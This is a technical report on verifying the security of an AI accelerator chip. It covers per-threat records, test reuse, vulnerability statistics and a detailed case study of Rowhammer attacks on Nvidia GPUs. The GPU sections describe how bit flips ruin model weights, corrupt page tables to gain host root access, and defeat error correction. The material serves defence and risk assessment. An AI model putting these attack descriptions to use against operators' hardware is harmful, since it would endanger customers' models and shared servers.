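Different teams usually keep RTL proofs, leakage measurements and penetration-test reports in different tools. Whoever decides whether to ship the example chip needs to see, for each threat, what engineers checked before tape-out, what they tested on the chip and what could still go wrong. The simplest way to provide this is a shared record with one entry per threat, where every team fills in its part.

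### One entry for each threat

*Securing Silicon*, by Al Faisal, Simon and colleagues, gives a good model for the design half of such a record. It lists the assets in OpenTitan's encryption block, the threats to them and ten security requirements. One entry covers the registers that hold encryption keys. The threat is that software reads out a key, the matching CWE weakness is improper access control, and the requirement is that the registers stay unreadable. The entry also requires tests to write to all 16 key registers and try to read each one. Tests built from these entries found a weakness in the design, as well as flaws the researchers had inserted on purpose.

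Their record stops before fabrication. A chip team also needs to record the test on the fabricated chip, the monitor for the threat while the chip is in use, the owner and the remaining risk. The table shows three completed entries for the example chip.

| | B requests an address in A's region | B reads activations left by A's last job | B flips bits in A's weights by Rowhammer |
|---|---|---|---|
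| Assumption | No job can change the region limits, and the firmware always sets them correctly | Working memory contains only zeros when a job starts | No pattern of memory accesses causes a flip that error correction misses |
| Design check | Formal proof of the address property and of the rules for owner labels and request sizes | Simulation of the firmware's clearing routine on the RTL | Proof that the correction circuit repairs any single flip and reports any double one |
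| Chip test | B requests A's addresses while the firmware creates, resizes and deletes regions | Fill the memory with a pattern, end A's job normally or by a crash, then let B read | Run known hammering patterns on every approved make of memory |
| Monitor in use | Refused requests, counted for each customer | Spot checks before a small share of jobs | Memory errors, logged by address and by running job |
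| Owner | Lead designer of the memory controller | Lead firmware engineer | Memory engineer |
| Remaining risk | A later firmware update sets wrong limits | Jobs that end in a way nobody tested | New patterns, or memory from a new supplier |

The design check in the Rowhammer column is much weaker than the other two because its proof covers only what the correction circuit does after a flip. The RTL contains nothing about how easily bits in the memory flip or how many flip together. A reader who saw only "proved" in a summary would miss this, so the record should state what each check establishes.

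Each result also needs a version number. A proof applies to one version of the RTL, and a chip test applies to one version of the silicon running one version of the firmware. If the firmware changes, the test results in the first two columns are out of date, but the proof of the correction circuit is still valid.

### Reusing simulation tests on silicon

Many chip tests repeat what the team already tried in simulation, so engineers don't have to write them all from scratch. The Portable Stimulus Standard is a language for describing a test once so that tools can generate versions for simulation, emulation and silicon. The standard came out in 2018 and has reached version 3.0, according to Electronic Design's *11 Myths About the Portable Stimulus Standard*.

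For the leftover activations, an engineer would describe four actions: A's job fills the working memory, A's job ends, B's job starts, and B reads the memory. The engineer would also add the rule that B reads only after A's job has ended. A tool can then generate many variations with different cores, memory sizes and ways of ending A's job.

*Case Study* (Chin, Edwards and colleagues) describes how Intel reuses tests across platforms. The test code has four layers. One chooses the settings and test data, and another programs the block under test. Both run unchanged on every platform. A thin layer beneath them handles access to memory and the operating system, and engineers rewrite it for each platform. The last layer, the drivers, can't move between platforms, but it makes up only about 10–15% of the code. Each test first checks which features and devices are present, because a simulated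 chip may be connected to a software imitation of a device instead of the real device.

Over four successive projects, tests first written for single blocks found between 63% and 83% of the bugs in the combined designs. Intel also runs these tests in the factory to screen out defective parts. These were functional tests, though. Al Faisal and colleagues wrote security tests in the portable language for simulation, emulation and FPGAs, but did not run them on a finished chip.

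The check for failure is the hard part to carry over from simulation to the chip. In simulation, a checker can look directly at every cell of the working memory. On the chip, B's job has to read the memory and send back what it finds. This check is less sensitive because it misses any data that B's test program isn't written to reach.

In return, the chip can repeat a test far more times. Suppose each run takes a million clock cycles. In ten hours, a simulator at 0.9 kHz completes about 32 runs, while the chip at 1.35 GHz completes more than 48 million, ignoring setup time. If the clearing routine fails only when a job ends at one particular moment, testing on the chip is much more likely to reveal the failure.

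Before trusting a passing test on silicon, the team should load firmware that skips the clearing step and confirm that the test fails, just as engineers insert faults into the RTL to test a property.

### From an escape to the next design

When a flaw reaches a later stage undetected, the team should repair it and find out which earlier check could have caught it. The threat may have been missing from the record, an assumption may have been false, the property may have been too weak, or the tests may never have created the conditions that expose the flaw. Each cause needs a different correction.

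Meta's deadlock, a circular wait between the control processor and queued data transfers, is a useful case to work through. For the next chip, an engineer could write the property that the control processor always receives requested data within a fixed number of cycles, however many other transfers are queued. The steps would be:

1. Run the property on the old RTL and confirm that it fails. If it passes, it doesn't describe the deadlock.
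2. Run it on the new design, with assumptions about how quickly the host replies.
3. Add the workload that triggered the deadlock to the tests for emulation and silicon.
4. Look for the same circular wait in other blocks and in products already on sale.

In its 2026 report, Intel notes that formal verification can also prove that a repair works, subject to the usual assumptions about inputs.

### Searching older products

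The last of those steps can reveal many flaws, because chip companies reuse blocks for years and a flaw in a new design often exists in older chips too. When Intel's engineers find a flaw in a coming product, they search existing products for variants of it, using equipment already in place for functional testing. Intel addressed 21 hardware vulnerabilities in 2024, all found by its own staff, and a significant number of them came from these searches.

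Flaws can survive for many years if nobody looks for them. Bryant (2026), in *Breaking the Root of Trust*, describes SinkClose, a flaw in AMD processors that dates from 2006 and that outside researchers disclosed in 2024. Another flaw, EntrySign, lasted through several generations because, according to the researchers who found it, the first four generations of AMD's Zen processors used a secret key that a US standards document prints as an example. Anyone who had noticed this in one generation could have checked the others in minutes. Bryant works for Intel and chose cases that make it look good, but the facts came from independent researchers.

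Intel also says it has "largely eliminated" stale-data flaws over about two years. These flaws expose information left over from earlier work, as when B reads A's old activations. Intel credits information flow tracking before fabrication and tighter rules for the interfaces between blocks. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't check the claim, but the approach makes sense. A rule about what may cross an interface covers every block that uses the interface, whereas patching individual leaks protects only the places where someone has already found one.

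A search of older products can find flaws that the company can't repair. Tom's Hardware's *Intel roasts AMD and Nvidia in its latest product security report* (2025) reports Intel's finding that AMD had six vulnerabilities with no planned fix, affecting 78 products. Managers who fear such a list may prefer not to search. A company should therefore decide in advance how it will tell customers about a flaw it can't fix.

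### What vulnerability counts measure

Searching harder also makes a company's published record look worse. The 21 hardware flaws were among 374 vulnerabilities that Intel patched in 2024, along with 272 in software and 81 in firmware, according to SecurityWeek's *Intel Patched 374 Vulnerabilities in 2024* (2025). The hardware figure was up on 2023, and Intel attributed the rise to better searching. A year earlier, Intel (2024) had presented a 39% fall in hardware and firmware vulnerabilities as an achievement. Either explanation may be right for its year, but no result would ever count against the company if it could always credit a fall to better products and a rise to better searching.

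Comparisons with rivals have the same weakness. Intel's 2026 report compares vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed from 2023 to 2025 in firmware that supports confidential computing and in firmware that runs on the root of trust, the security processor that the rest of the system relies on.

| | AMD, found internally | AMD, found by outsiders | Intel, found internally | Intel, found by outsiders |
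|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing firmware | 36 | 19 | 26 | 5 |
| Root-of-trust firmware | 72 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 32 | 38 | 5 |

Intel concludes from these figures that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in the first category and seven times as many in the second. But AMD found most of its flaws itself and chose to publish them. According to a note in the report, 2023 was the first full year in which AMD did so. If AMD had kept the flaws it found itself secret, its total would have been 32 against Intel's 43, and AMD would have looked like the safer choice.

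Outsiders found 32 flaws for AMD and 5 for Intel, which is better evidence in Intel's favour because neither company controls what outsiders discover. For processors released since the start of 2023, Intel counts ten externally found vulnerabilities for AMD and one for itself. Both counts depend on how many researchers study each company's chips. The two roots of trust also aren't equivalent, since Intel notes that AMD's handles many more tasks.

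Vulnerability counts also don't reflect successful reviews, because they leave out flaws caught before they could harm customers. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*, Google confirmed ten vulnerabilities when it reviewed TDX before its release, and none received a CVE identifier, although Intel rated one 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

A customer comparing chip suppliers would learn more from three other numbers: how long flawed chips had been on sale before anyone found the flaws, what share of the flaws outsiders found, and how many remain unrepaired. Intel reports an 80% reduction in security escapes for products developed since 2019, which is closer to the right measure but would be more convincing with the underlying counts.

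### Threats that nobody listed

Every check in the record starts from a threat that someone thought of. An invented example shows how much this matters.

Suppose a chip faces 100 real threats and the team's threat model lists 90 of them. Design checks catch 70% of the listed threats, which leaves 27. Chip tests catch half of those, which leaves 13.5. Adding the 10 unlisted threats gives 23.5 that reach customers. In general, if m threats are unlisted, design checks catch a share d of the listed ones, and chip tests catch a share c of those left, then m + (100 − m)(1 − d)(1 − c) threats reach customers.

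| | Missing from the model | Design checks catch | Chip tests catch, of the rest | Threats remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 70% | 50% | 23.5 |
| Better checks | 10 | 90% | 90% | 10.9 |
| Better list | 5 | 70% | 50% | 19.25 |
| Better checks and list | 5 | 90% | 90% | 5.95 |
| Chip tests repeat the design checks' mistakes | 10 | 70% | 10% | 34.3 |

At the starting point, better checks help more than a better list. But once both rates reach 90%, 10 of the 10.9 remaining threats are ones nobody listed, and perfect checks would remove only the other 0.9. A team in that position should spend its next month looking for missing threats.

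The last row shows the risk of reusing tests. If the chip tests come from the same descriptions as the simulation tests, they repeat the same wrong assumptions and catch little that simulation missed. People who haven't seen the design tests should therefore write some of the chip tests. The example is slightly too pessimistic because it assumes that nobody ever finds an unlisted threat, whereas open-ended penetration testing is meant to find such threats.

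The reviews of TDX offer some evidence that a different team finds different flaws. Before version 1.5 came out, Microsoft and Intel spent several months reviewing its architecture, design and code and then held a joint hackathon, according to Intel. Intel's technical summary lists at least six vulnerabilities. Valamehr (2026) reports in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that Google then studied the released code for five months in 2025 and found five more, along with 35 lesser weaknesses and suggestions. One of the five let a malicious host switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode while moving it between servers and read everything in it, according to CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities In Xeon's TDX Security Feature*. The host could do this after the machine had passed attestation.

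Being new to the code may not fully explain Google's finding, because Google also concentrated on two features and used AI tools, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the earlier reviewers may not have had. Still, Google found a way to defeat the code's main purpose after two other capable companies had examined it carefully.

### What the evidence must show before release

For each serious threat to the example chip, the release meeting should see that:

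- the owner of every assumption has confirmed it for the version going on sale
- the design check ran on the RTL that went to tape-out, and not on an earlier draft
- the chip test ran on locked chips with the release firmware, and the team has seen the test fail when the protection was off
- the monitor raised an alarm when someone staged the attack.

Missing evidence is different from a known risk. If nobody has measured how many traces an attacker needs to recover A's weights, the executive who signs for the remaining risk has no basis for judging it. The options are then to run the test or to treat the threat as real.

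When a test does find a flaw, the decision depends heavily on whether firmware can repair it.

| Flaw on the example chip | Repair |
|---|---|
| Firmware gives A and B overlapping regions | Firmware update |
| Working memory keeps A's activations | Firmware update, with a short delay between jobs |
| Some jobs stall the control processor | Firmware update if the data can take another route, as at Meta |
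| The address check ignores the end of a long request | New chip, or firmware that forbids long requests and slows every job |
| The debug port is open until firmware locks it | New chip, because the port is open before any firmware runs |
| The permanent start-up code accepts altered firmware | New chip, because nobody can rewrite that code |

The five vulnerabilities that Google found in TDX 1.5 were in updatable code, and Intel patched all of them. If the same mistakes had been in the circuits, customers might have had to give up the feature. This is a reason to implement some security decisions in firmware, although an attacker may try to replace updatable firmware. A planned update counts as a repair only if the chip blocks rollback to the old version and operators install the new one.

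The maker usually has options besides shipping the chip as it is or doing a respin. If the address check is faulty, the maker could sell the first chips for use by one customer at a time and allow sharing only on the corrected version. B would then never run beside A on a faulty chip, so the flaw would matter much less.

The company should limit which risks an executive may accept. A's weights belong to A, so the chip's maker shouldn't accept a risk to them without telling A. Each acceptance should also have an expiry date, after which somebody must renew it or fix the flaw. Otherwise, a risk the company accepted for three months to meet a launch date can last as long as the chip.

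Some records exist mainly to satisfy an auditor. Typical signs are that no test has ever failed, the remaining risk is always "low", most entries date from the week before launch, the entries didn't change after a respin, or a monitor writes to a log nobody reads. A simple check is to pick a few entries at random and ask each owner to repeat the chip test that day. If an owner can't find the test or has left the company, the other entries may be unreliable too.

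### Whether a standard test exists yet

A chip team has to design most of this itself. In 2025 Islam and colleagues found no comprehensive, standard platform for testing the security of AI accelerators. Existing tools mostly addressed performance and general correctness. They called for common benchmarks and for a single process that combines simulation, formal verification and tests on silicon.

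Part of that gap has closed. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project, which already ran the SAFE review programme, published S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for data-centre devices that includes a category for accelerators. *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes a company's review service, gives examples of the requirements: devices must block rollback to old firmware, and their root of trust must resist fault injection and side channels. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether the device is still secure and why.

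*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a common process for the reviews. Reviewers start from the maker's threat model, or write one if none exists. They then examine single components, the interactions between components and, at the most demanding level, resistance to physical attack. After the maker has fixed what it can, the reviewers test again. They don't give a pass or fail grade, and the maker decides whether to publish the result, so a missing report could mean a bad review or no review.

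Even with common requirements and a common review process, two approved firms could test the same accelerator with different methods and find different flaws, so a buyer couldn't compare their results by score. None of the requirements the article describes deals with a model's weights or with two customers sharing one accelerator, which are the main concerns for the example chip.

Researchers say the rest of the gap is still open. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* lists benchmarks, evaluation criteria and reliable reference answers for accelerators among the unsolved problems. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* noted that the industry lacks common attestation standards for checking that different protected environments, such as AMD's and the one on Nvidia's H100, are secure and working as intended. The 2025 finding therefore still holds for tests but no longer for requirements.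 Until a shared test exists, a buyer comparing two accelerators should ask each maker for the same few entries from its record, including the test results and the firmware version they apply to.

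## Revising the threat model when an assumption fails: Rowhammer on GPUs

An entry in a chip's record can go out of date even if the chip and its firmware stay the same, because researchers find better attacks. Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, is a well-documented example. Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers overturned a series of assumptions about Rowhammer on Nvidia GPUs.

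Suppose the example chip went on sale at the start of 2025. Its external memory is GDDR6, a type of graphics memory found on many workstation cards, and operators can turn its error correction on or off. Rowhammer was already a familiar problem on servers and phones, but nobody had shown it on a separate graphics card, so the team might have assumed that B couldn't flip bits in graphics memory. The team also had technical reasons to think this. A GPU can take about four times as long as an ordinary processor to reach its memory. Graphics memory refreshes its cells (restores their electric charge) more often, which leaves an attacker less time to disturb them.

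### July 2025: one flip ruins a model

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, overcame both obstacles on an RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found only eight bit flips in four of the card's memory banks (the sections into which a memory chip is divided), but according to their summary, a single flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

The damage depended on which bit flipped, as in the earlier calculation for the number 0.5. Flips in the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight destroyed the accuracy of all five image-recognition networks the researchers tried. A flip in a fraction bit lowered one network's accuracy from 80.26% to 80.24%. The attacker couldn't choose the weight precisely, so the researchers tried up to 50 positions per model, which took about half an hour, though eight tries were usually enough.

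In these tests the attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, with error correction (ECC) turned off. In a notice of 9 July, quoted in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025), Nvidia pointed out that ECC was off. The company advised customers to turn it on for workstation and data-centre products from the Volta generation to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

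On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that enabling ECC slowed machine-learning work by 3 to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. ECC also takes up about 6.5% of the memory, or roughly 3 GB of the card's 48 GB. If A's and B's models already filled the example chip's memory, the operator would have to move one of them to another chip.

| Assumed | Learned | New assumption | Who must act |
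|---|---|---|---|
| B cannot flip bits in graphics memory | One flip can ruin A's model if error correction is off | Error correction is on, and it catches every flip B can cause | The operator turns it on; model developers check that both models still fit |

### April 2026: from wrong answers to control of the server

Two teams working separately published GDDRHammer and GeForge on 2 April 2026, and the Toronto group behind GPUHammer followed a day later with GPUBreach. All three attacks corrupt the GPU's page tables, which determine which memory each program can reach. Nvidia's GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as customers' data, so a bit flip in the right place can give an attacker access to everyone else's data.

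From there, GDDRHammer and GeForge gave the attacker full control of the host server's memory, but only with the IOMMU off, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The IOMMU is a circuit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access, and it is off by default in BIOS settings. The same article reports that GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000.

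With the IOMMU on, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) still gained root access, meaning full administrator control of the host. The IOMMU has to let a GPU write to its own driver's buffers, and the driver trusts the data in them. The attack works by corrupting that data. Any untrusted program running on the GPU can carry it out, even if no victim shares the card. Lin and colleagues also copied cryptographic keys and a language model's weights out of GPU memory. They reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single branch in one of Nvidia's mathematics libraries.

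All of this still required ECC to be off, which by then went against Nvidia's advice. But Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default on A6000 and A4000 cards. A customer who rents such a card may not have permission to turn ECC on.

Unlike Nvidia's chips, the example chip keeps its region limits in internal registers, where Rowhammer can't reach them. But the firmware might save copies in external memory, for instance while it suspends a job, and then restore a corrupted copy. The team had ranked Rowhammer fifth of eight threats because it expected the harm to be wrong answers. Rowhammer belongs near the top until somebody has checked for such copies, because a corrupted one could make B the equivalent of a host administrator.

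| Asset | Assumed | Learned | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's weights | Flips can damage the weights but not reveal them | Flips in access-control data can let B read them | Designers and firmware engineers find all such data in external memory, then move or protect it |
| The host server | The IOMMU contains a compromised chip | An attacker can go through the driver's own buffers | Driver developers check everything the chip writes; the operator confirms that the IOMMU is on |

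### August 2026: error correction fails

Earlier attacks on GPUs used many of their memory accesses as decoys to divert the memory's built-in defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked out when that defence acts and, between those times, accessed the rows next to their target up to 6.6 times as intensely as earlier attacks had. With ECC off, they attacked four banks on each of four cards for 24 hours per bank.

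| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per GB | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

A block here is 16 bytes of data with its own error-correcting code. The code corrects one flip and detects two, but three flips can look like one, and the code then changes the wrong bit. The four banks hold less than 2% of each card's memory, so the figures per gigabyte are projections.

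ECC had seemed sufficient because the earlier attack caused so few flips that two would probably never land in the same block. If n flips land at random among N blocks, about n²/(2N) blocks receive two. The four A6000 banks contain about 33.6 million blocks, so GPUHammer's 22 flips would produce about 0.000007 double flips, while GPUThor's 57,247 would produce about 49, close to the 53 that Lin and colleagues counted. Multiplying the number of flips by 2,600 multiplies the double flips by nearly seven million. Nvidia's 2025 notice had relied on a paper showing that ECC stopped a handful of single flips, which did not show that ECC would stop a much stronger attack.

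The researchers could test this directly only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud that didn't let them turn on ECC. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives the first results, which were 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption from hammering one bank for a day. The conference paper covers four banks and reports 94 uncorrectable errors, about one an hour, but still one silent corruption. One event is too few to estimate how often silent corruption happens.

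An uncorrectable error stops every job on the card until someone resets it. If each repair takes 0.3 hours, as one study of cloud GPUs found, an attacker could keep the card out of service 22.7% of the time. The card qualified for replacement as defective after nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to induce. An operator who simply returned it would lose the evidence, and the attacker could start again on the new card.

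Silent corruption is more dangerous because nothing crashes. Lin and colleagues found one instance of it and used it to gain root access to the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

They also got root access through errors that ECC had detected, though only with the IOMMU off. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, and programs could use the bad data during that time. This attack would work even if the proof of the correction circuit in the example chip's record were correct, because the proof doesn't cover what the chip does after reporting a double flip.

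| Assumed | Learned | New assumption | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction catches every flip B can cause | Three flips in a block can pass for one | No known attack puts three flips in one block of this memory | The memory engineer tests every approved make; the operator keeps A and B on separate chips until the results are in |
| A detected error can only stop a job | Programs can use bad data after the chip detects it | No job can use data that the chip has reported as uncorrectable | Designers test this on silicon; firmware engineers see whether an update can enforce it |

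ECC is still worth enabling. Without it, the complete attack on the A6000 took 1.1 minutes, down from 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method. With ECC on, finding a usable set of flips took about four days. The hammering also produces error counts during that time, which give the operator a chance to notice the attack.

### Disclosure dates and Nvidia's guidance

The Toronto group told Nvidia about each of its attacks months before the public heard of them.

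| Attack | Nvidia told | Made public | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 15 January 2025 | July 2025 | Notice of 9 July: turn on ECC |
| GPUBreach | 11 November 2025 | 3 April 2026 | Said it might update its notice |
| GPUThor | 29 April 2026 | 25 August 2026 | New notice of 21 August |

The group also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so the large cloud companies had time to prepare. Smaller operators and customers such as A probably learned of GPUThor from the notice or the news.

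According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, Nvidia's August guidance is to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, review how customers share GPUs, and monitor memory errors and unexpected resets. Nvidia recommends data-centre products for higher-assurance work. Operators should not treat ECC alone as a complete defence, and a driver update can't fully fix the problem.

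According to Nvidia, a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. "Substantially limit" is a fair description of the results on the A6000, where 27 of the 95 errors were suitable for an attack. Of those, 26 were detected errors, which the researchers could exploit only with the IOMMU off. The other was the silent corruption, which they could exploit with the IOMMU on.

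GPUThor has no CVE identifier, because Rowhammer is a general class of attack rather than a flaw in one product. A chip company that reopens threat-model entries only when a new CVE appears would have missed GPUThor. Someone also has to follow vendors' notices and security conferences, and the assumption's owner is the obvious person to do it.

### What each team can change

**Hardware designers** would do better to refresh only the rows in danger than to refresh all the memory more often. On the A6000, the lowest number of accesses to one row that caused a flip was about 12,300, and an attacker can make at most about 500,000 accesses to a bank between refreshes. To rule out flips, all the memory would have to be refreshed about 40 times as often, which is impractical because refreshing takes time away from useful work. Two newer features of memory standards support refreshing only the rows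 in danger. Refresh Management gives the memory extra time to protect heavily used rows, and Per-Row Activation Counting counts the accesses to each row.

Both features depend on the memory maker. A chip designer can act alone by building a similar defence into the memory controller, or by using an error-correcting code that corrects several flips at once. Lin and colleagues expect stronger codes to use more memory and slow the GPU more than the present one does. Another option is to keep customers' data physically apart. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate memory channels, so B's rows are never next to A's. This would have stopped GPUHammer's attack on another customer's weights, but it might not protect page tables stored in B's own share.

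**Security staff** can act at once, since isolation and alarms don't require a new chip. Stopping strangers from sharing a GPU is the surest measure, but it is expensive. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) notes that short-term GPU capacity already costs twice as much as long-term capacity. Isolation doesn't stop a malicious program that has a GPU to itself, so operators need to restrict untrusted code too.

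An alarm on corrected errors should respond to a sudden rise as well as a high total, because the A6000's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops counting. At the card's highest rate of 1,501 flips an hour, an attack could reach that point within hours. Ordinary users can also read the counter, and Lin and colleagues used it to learn when they had caused a flip. Hiding the counter would help only partly, because correcting an error also measurably slowed their program.

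Model developers such as A can limit the damage but can't prevent the attack. Storing weights as 8-bit integers removes the exponent bits that made GPUHammer so destructive. Repeated checksums of the stored weights would detect simple flips, and A could repair the most sensitive layers from a second copy kept elsewhere. But checksums would not detect GPUBreach's change to the mathematics library, which left the weights intact. To detect that, A could send the chip a few requests with known answers every hour, or repeat some live requests on a second chip. Nothing A does to its model would stop B from copying it once B can read all of memory.

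### What the team could have foreseen before fabrication

No check of the example chip's RTL would have found this weakness, because it is in memory the company buys. But the general danger was easy to see, because researchers had demonstrated or simulated every main step of the attack on ordinary computers by the time Nvidia introduced the A6000 in late 2020.

| Step | Ordinary computers | GPU memory |
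|---|---|---|
| Flip bits | 2014 | 2025 |
| Gain control through page tables | 2015 | 2026 |
| Ruin a neural network with one flip | 2019, in simulation | 2025 |
| Defeat error correction | 2019 | 2026 |

The team could not have known how well a particular make of graphics memory would resist Rowhammer. Manufacturers keep their built-in defences secret, and outside researchers lacked open test equipment for GDDR6. A company that buys memory in large quantities can find out more before choosing a supplier. It can ask how many accesses cause a flip and have its own engineers attack samples. The engineers need to check the supplier's answer on several samples, because memory varies. The A5000 and A6000 use the same GPU design, but the A5000 had more than three times as many flips per gigabyte.

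Simulation can help earlier. *HammerSim* (2026) models Rowhammer across a whole system, so a team could use a tool like it to compare controller designs. The results would still depend on what the team knew about the memory.

After GPUHammer, the team could also have written a better assumption, such as "No known attack exceeds 1,700 flips per gigabyte", which someone can check against each new paper. By the same n²/2N formula, a 48 GB card should have about one block with two flips at roughly that rate. GDDRHammer reached 758 flips per gigabyte in April 2026. If that rate held across the whole card, about one card in five would contain a double flip, although finding it at GDDRHammer's 20 flips an hour could take more than two months. The rate was close enough to the 1,700 limit to justify a review four months before GPUThor became public.

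A review in April 2026 couldn't have changed the circuits of a chip already on sale, so the team needed to ask before tape-out what it could still change once the chip was on sale if error correction failed. Firmware that can refresh chosen rows, or assign A and B to different banks, would have been useful against attacks invented after tape-out.

### Which memory is known to be vulnerable

The published GPUThor results come from four Nvidia cards, each a different model from the Ampere generation. Samsung made the A6000's memory, but the researchers couldn't identify the maker of the other cards' memory. They also tried the attack on 1 GB of memory in several other GPUs and found no flips. These GPUs included newer workstation cards, the L4 and L40 data-centre cards, a GeForce 4090 with GDDR6X memory, and an A10, which uses GDDR6 and the same GPU design as the A6000. Their memory may resist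 Rowhammer, or flipping its bits may only require a different method.

Most large AI models run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips. The Toronto group found no bit flips on an A100 in 2025 or on an A30 in 2026. Nvidia says no flips appeared on GDDR6X or HBM2e cards under the same attack, according to The Next Web. None of these results covers the H100 or Blackwell cards with HBM3.

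HBM is not immune in principle. On laboratory equipment, researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 accesses to a row, not many more than the A6000's memory needs. Newer memory chips have built-in error correction, which can hide single flips from a tester and can make mistakes when several bits flip. The A100 and later server GPUs can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it. Lin and colleagues argue that a silent triple flip would still allow a takeover on such a card, but nobody in these studies has produced one in HBM.

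Better defences in the memory may not last either. DDR5 server memory resists Rowhammer better than DDR4, but Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered its defences in *Phoenix* and found the remaining blind spots.

No attacks of this kind on GPUs are publicly known outside the laboratory. TechSpot reported none when GPUHammer appeared, and Root (2026) still called such an attack "largely theoretical" in *GPUThor*, a September article for the security firm Kaspersky. This is only mildly reassuring, because silent corruption doesn't appear in error logs and an operator could mistake repeated crashes for a faulty card. The Toronto group also planned to publish GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, which would make the attack much easier to try. The owner of the example chip's Rowhammer entry should run that code against every approved make of memory as soon as it is available.
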